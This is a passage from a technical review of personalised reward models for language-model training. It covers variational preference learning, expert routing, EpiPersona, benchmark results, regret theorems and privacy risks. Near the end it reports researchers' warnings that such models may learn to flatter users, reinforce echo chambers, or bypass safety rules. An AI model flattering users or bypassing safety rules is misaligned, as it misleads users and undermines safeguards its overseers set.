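where g depends on how certain the limit has to be. V_within is how much the loss varies from one judgement to another by the same rater, and V_between is how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. More judgements per rater reduce only the first kind of variation, while more raters reduce both.

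If the two kinds are equal, ten raters who judge 100 pairs each leave a gap about seven times as large as 1,000 raters who judge one pair each. Ten raters also have only about a 10% chance of including anyone from a group that makes up 1% of the population, while 1,000 would include about ten such people. But training also has to learn each rater's weights, and a single judgement gives almost no information about them, so a developer can't simply minimise this gap.

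### Tests on simulated raters

To test the method, Barreto and colleagues used a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored answers for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated rater chose between answers using a weighted sum of the four scores. The reward model received the choices but not the scores.

In one pool of 120 raters, most cared about a single quality. The researchers then adapted the reward model to three new users. Adaptation clearly helped the least typical user, who valued helpfulness and truthfulness but preferred answers that followed instructions less closely. It hardly helped the other two, whose preferences were close to those of most raters.

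A second pool also had 120 raters, but every type of rater had an opposite. A pooled reward model did no better than chance, because the raters' choices contradicted each other. The reward-feature model predicted the three new users' choices about as well as it had with the first pool. It was then compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, using the same ten comparisons from each user, which those two models received in the prompt. The reward-feature model beat both on the first two users and matched them on the third.

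In a third experiment, the researchers replaced the four qualities with simple ones such as the length of an answer and its number of adjectives. The model then predicted 80% to 90% of the new users' choices. After 30 comparisons, the researchers used the model to pick the best of 40 answers for the second user. Its pick suited that user better than a pooled model's pick in 66% of cases, excluding ties.

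Barreto and colleagues also treated eight public reward models as raters, training on seven and adapting to the eighth. They kept only pairs on which at least three of the eight disagreed with the majority. Given enough comparisons, the adapted model matched or significantly beat the pooled model for every held-out "rater", including three that the researchers describe as having minority preferences. They report results for these atypical raters separately, which is rare. However, each of the eight models had learned from many people's choices, so none reproduces a single person's habits and mistakes.

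### Inferring a hidden vector from past choices

An earlier method omits the third step. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder, a second network that reads a rater's past comparisons and outputs a hidden vector z, a list of numbers representing that person's preferences. The reward model then scores each new answer with z as an extra input. In the version that *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes, language models encode the past and new answers, and a small network combines the encoded new answers with z to score them.

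A few comparisons can't determine z exactly, so the encoder outputs a bell curve for each number in the vector. Training maximises

$$\text{average } \log P(\text{rater's choices} \mid z) - \beta \times D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid \text{past choices}) \,\|\, N(0, I)\big)$$

where q is the encoder's output and N(0, I) is a standard bell curve for each number. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second is a penalty for describing a rater as different from the standard, and β sets its strength.

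The width of q shows how uncertain the model still is about a rater. Poddar and colleagues use that uncertainty to choose which comparisons to ask for next, which greatly reduces the number needed. They report improvements of 10% to 25% over earlier methods in simulated robotics and language tasks. But according to Barreto and colleagues, those tests covered only raters who were also in the training data. On the data with GPT-4's scores, the two methods did almost equally well for such raters, at 61.5% and 61.6%.

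The penalty is smallest when the encoder gives every rater the same bell curve. If the reward model can predict reasonably well without z, training may produce this result, and the model then predicts the same scores for every rater, as a pooled reward model would. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) maps the hidden vectors of users with different types of preference. The types form separate clusters in one of its three maps and are indistinguishable in the other two.

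### Why atypical raters are served last

Even when training goes well, a method that starts from the average rater needs more evidence about some people than others. Suppose raters' weights for brevity have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Before a new rater makes any choices, the best estimate of their weight is 1. It has a precision, or one divided by the variance, of 1. If each comparison adds 0.2 units of precision, the estimate after n comparisons for a rater whose true weight is w is

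$$\hat{w} = \frac{1 + 0.2\,n\,w}{1 + 0.2\,n}$$

| Comparisons | Estimate for a rater at −1.5 | Estimate for a rater at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 1.10 |
| 20 | −1.00 | 1.16 |

These figures are an illustration. They leave out noise by assuming that a rater's comparisons always average out to the true weight.

The rater at −1.5 dislikes brief answers, but the estimate stays positive until the fourth comparison, so the reward model favours brief answers for them until then. The estimate for the other rater is within 0.2 of the true value before they have judged anything. The estimate for the rater at −1.5 takes 58 comparisons to get that close.

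The estimate starts from the average because real choices are noisy. If we treat each comparison as a measurement with a variance of 5, matching the precision of 0.2, an estimate from two comparisons alone has an expected squared error of 2.5 for every rater. Starting from the average reduces this error to 0.7 across the population and 0.2 for the rater at 1.2, but raises it to 3.4 for the rater at −1.5. A developer who chooses the method with the lowest average error will therefore make this rater's scores less accurate.

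More informative comparisons reduce the problem. If a system chose comparisons that added 0.6 units of precision each, the estimate for the rater at −1.5 would have the right sign after two comparisons instead of four. Leaving out the average isn't practical for a model with many features, because many different sets of 32 weights would fit ten comparisons perfectly.

### When the shared features leave something out

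More comparisons from a rater won't help the model learn a preference about something its shared features don't measure. For example, a blind rater may reject answers formatted as wide tables. If no choice in the training data depended on tables, the model may have no feature for them, and it will fit this rater's choices using the features it does have. If tables mostly appear in long answers, it will predict that the rater dislikes length and give low scores to long answers in plain prose, even though a screen reader handles those well.

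Barreto and colleagues point out a related limit in methods that describe each person as a mixture of a few typical raters. If the typical raters' weights for brevity are 0.5 and 2, every mixture's weight lies between them. The rater whose weight is −1.5 can't get an estimate below 0.5, however many comparisons they make.

The raters who supplied the training data determine whether the model's features cover what a new rater cares about. Suppose those raters all give warmth and brevity equal weight. Their choices then depend only on the sum of the two, so training doesn't push the model to measure them separately. To predict the choices of a new rater who likes warm answers but dislikes brief ones, the model needs the difference between warmth and brevity, which it couldn't learn from the earlier choices.

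*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) turns this idea into a theorem about regret, which is how much less a user values the recommended answer than the best one available. The result depends on whether users' weights vary in every direction that could change which answer is best for somebody. If they do, a simple method that repeatedly refits its estimates to all the choices so far keeps total regret within a fixed limit, however long it runs. If they don't, the worst-case total regret of every method in a broad class grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices. Kang therefore calls diversity among users necessary and sufficient for keeping regret bounded.

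A simpler test is enough to guarantee the condition. One averages the products of users' weights in a matrix and checks that it has full rank, meaning that no combination of features goes unused by everyone:

$$G = \text{average over users of } \lambda_u \lambda_u^{\top}$$

where λ_u lists user u's weights. If everyone has weights (1, 1) for warmth and brevity, all four entries of G are 1 and the test fails. If 1% of users instead have weights (1, −1), the test succeeds, but only just. The choices of that 1% are almost the only evidence that warmth and brevity are separate, and by the matrix's own measure the evidence about their difference is 99 times weaker than the evidence about their sum. A fixed limit on regret can still be a very high one.

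Calling diversity "necessary" may also be an overstatement. Kang assumes that each user's best answer beats every other answer by at least a fixed margin, under every reward model the method considers. Two reward models with almost the same scores must then recommend the same answers, so the theorem's own assumptions seem to rule out the case in which diversity fails. Kang's guarantee for a fixed dataset of past choices doesn't require diversity.

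The theorem also doesn't cover the newcomer in the example, because it assumes a fixed set of users who all keep giving feedback. In the main simulation, regret levelled off as predicted, but the run used 400,000 choices from only ten simulated users. Each made about 40,000 choices, while a real user might make a few dozen.

### Experts that a few examples can recombine

The building blocks can be experts as well as single features. In Xu and colleagues' model, a router sets how much each expert's score counts based on the prompt. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* that conventional training gives all the experts similar weights and makes them score answers in similar ways. Changing the weights then makes little difference.

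The training loss includes three additional terms. One rewards the router for relying on few experts at a time, another rewards it for using all the experts about equally over many prompts, and the third penalises experts whose scores rise and fall together. On questions from online forums, this produced experts that specialised by topic, although training never used the topic labels. Of the prompts that relied most on a given expert, 85% belonged to its main topic, compared with 61% under conventional training.

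Wang and colleagues personalise the model by freezing the experts and adjusting only the router. They tested this on the dataset by Pitis and colleagues in which the better answer depends entirely on the stated criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour. They gave the model 50 examples for one criterion, then had it judge new pairs by that criterion. The table shows average accuracy over seven criteria.

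| Training of the experts | Before adapting | After 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 43.9% | 53.5% |
| Sparse | 46.3% | 72.1% |

After five examples, the gain was already about 14 points. On humour, the sparse model was right only 30% of the time before adapting, because it had learned to score the serious answer higher. After adapting, it was right 81% of the time.

But a criterion is much easier to learn than a person. All 50 examples follow the same criterion, whereas a real rater weighs several things at once and sometimes makes mistakes. On PersonalLLM, a test organised by user, the sparse model gained only 2.5 points from adapting, but the conventional one lost 0.7, so the specialised experts still helped. Wang and colleagues report these results by criterion or as an average over users, with no separate figure for atypical users. The router's weights also can't be negative,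 so the model can represent a rater who wants the opposite of what one expert rewards only if another expert rewards that opposite.

### How well the methods predict real people

PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models, is a harder test because its 1,500 participants from 75 countries had their own preferences. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used it to test *EpiPersona*, a method that tries to separate a person's lasting preferences from the demands of a particular conversation.

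EpiPersona converts a rater's past comparisons into vectors that are meant to capture the reasons for each choice. It replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a shared codebook, which is learned from all raters in training. It then scores new answers using the rater's codebook entries and the current conversation. No rater or conversation in the test had appeared in training. The table shows how often each reward model predicted the rater's choice when built on each of two language models. The figures are uncertain by about 1.5 to 1.8 points either way.

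| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| LoRe (weighted sum of shared score functions) | 53.6% | 51.7% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| EpiPersona | 60.2% | 58.5% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The best result beats the pooled model by 3.7 points, but with the larger language model the gain shrinks to 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. LoRe, which has the weighted-sum form that worked well on simulated raters, did worse than the pooled model here. The researchers ran all the competing methods themselves and may have tuned their own method more carefully. Still, Kang also cites research in which reward models without personalisation often matched or beat personalised ones.

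In another version, EpiPersona writes a description of what the rater probably wants, which an AI judge uses to choose between two answers. On PRISM, this raised one judge's accuracy from 56.3% to 59.4%. It helped most when the new conversation was unlike the rater's earlier ones. EpiPersona was 4.3 points less accurate on such conversations than on familiar ones, while two methods that summarise preferences in words were 14 to 18 points less accurate. Zhang and colleagues also say the benefit was clearest for raters with little past feedback.

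Raters with little feedback aren't necessarily atypical, though. The paper presents its method as a way of serving minority groups, but its main results don't report accuracy for those groups separately. The method may misjudge atypical raters, because when a rater has an unusual reason for a choice, it assigns them the nearest common one.

An average can't show whether a model predicts each rater well, as the earlier example of two raters who always dissent showed. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a more extreme example. One group chooses an option 80% of the time and an equally large group chooses it 20% of the time, but a model predicts the reverse. Its prediction for the whole population, 50%, is exactly right, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. They add that predicting individuals accurately doesn't show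 that a system represents the range of views in a population.

### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. The source data lists what each user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet those requirements and another to avoid them. A reward model is correct if it scores the first answer higher.

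Human annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5. The intended answers averaged about 4.9 for how well they met the user's requirements, and the others about 1.5. The researchers say the two kinds of answer differ only in this respect, but annotators also rated the intended answers more helpful, at about 4.9 compared with 4.4. A reward model could therefore get some pairs right by judging general quality.

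The highest accuracy was 75.9%, by Gemini 3 Flash on the lifestyle questions. It had also written all the answers, so it may have had an advantage. In the main test, general-purpose models like this one received no information about the user. Their scores therefore measure how often a user's requirements match what most people would want, and are weak evidence of how well the models can personalise.

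Giving the models each user's past questions lowered their accuracy. When another model first turned those questions into a list of likely requirements, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the models were given the user's actual requirements. The main difficulty is therefore inferring what a user wants, as it was in Ghate and colleagues' test with long user profiles.

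Models designed for personalisation did no better. Variational preference learning scored between 58% and 67% depending on the topic, and PAL, which describes people as mixtures of typical raters, scored close to 50%. The benchmark is an unfair test of both methods, because they are meant to learn from several comparisons by the same person and it has only one question per user. For the same reason, it can't show how quickly a model learns about an atypical rater. Ma and colleagues report results by topic, not by type of user.

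Ma and colleagues also checked whether a high score on the benchmark predicts better answers in use. Six reward models each picked the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and each was also used to train that model. An AI judge with the users' requirements then rated the results. The six models' ranking on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking at picking answers and 0.37 with their ranking at training. For two earlier benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. But with only six models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues reply that about 1,000 questions per topic make each model's accuracy precise, which is true but doesn't make up for having only six models to compare.

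### What a set of weights reveals

Learned weights can reveal things a rater never stated. Zhang and colleagues warn that their codebook entries may encode political beliefs, health conditions or income, and that someone could use them for covert profiling or for messages aimed at a person's psychological weaknesses. Removing names doesn't solve this, because an unusual set of weights can identify a rater, and the raters who need personal weights most are the ones with unusual sets. In the brevity example, about 0.6% of raters would have a weight below −1.5. If two independent features each had a weight that rare, only about one rater in 26,000 would have both.

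Federated learning can protect each person's data by keeping it on their own device and sending out only updates to the shared model. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) applies it to variational preference learning, estimating the hidden vector separately for each user. Reward features would also suit federated learning, since fitting a few dozen weights takes little computing power.

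Zhang and colleagues also suggest differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single person's data can noticeably change the result. This limits what the model can learn from atypical raters. For example, if only one person in the training data cares about tables, the model can't learn a feature for tables from their choices, because the noise hides that person's influence.

### When personal weights reinforce existing views

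A reward model that learns what one user likes will also learn that the user likes to be agreed with. Barreto and colleagues warn that this could lead to flattery, polarised opinion and echo chambers. In their simulation, some raters preferred less truthful answers, and the model learned that preference like any other, which shows that the method doesn't distinguish between tastes and standards. Wang and colleagues add that a model fitted closely to one person might bypass safety rules or encourage addictive use.

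Barreto and colleagues suggest limiting either the features or the weights. For example, a developer could give every rater the same positive weight for truthfulness and let only the weights for style vary. Someone would then have to decide which disagreements are matters of taste.

The risk of false answers also depends on how the developer uses the scores. If a personalised reward model only chooses among answers that a language model has already written, it can't select a falsehood that none of them contains. Training the language model on the same scores removes that protection, because the trained model can give answers that the original would hardly ever have given.

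Personal weights can also become outdated. If the system in the brevity example has learned from 100 of a person's comparisons and their tastes then change, it needs another 105 before its estimate moves halfway to the new weight. Barreto and colleagues note that developers can keep updating the weights to follow such changes. That works only if the user still sees answers they might now prefer, and a system that is confident about their old tastes will seldom show them such answers.
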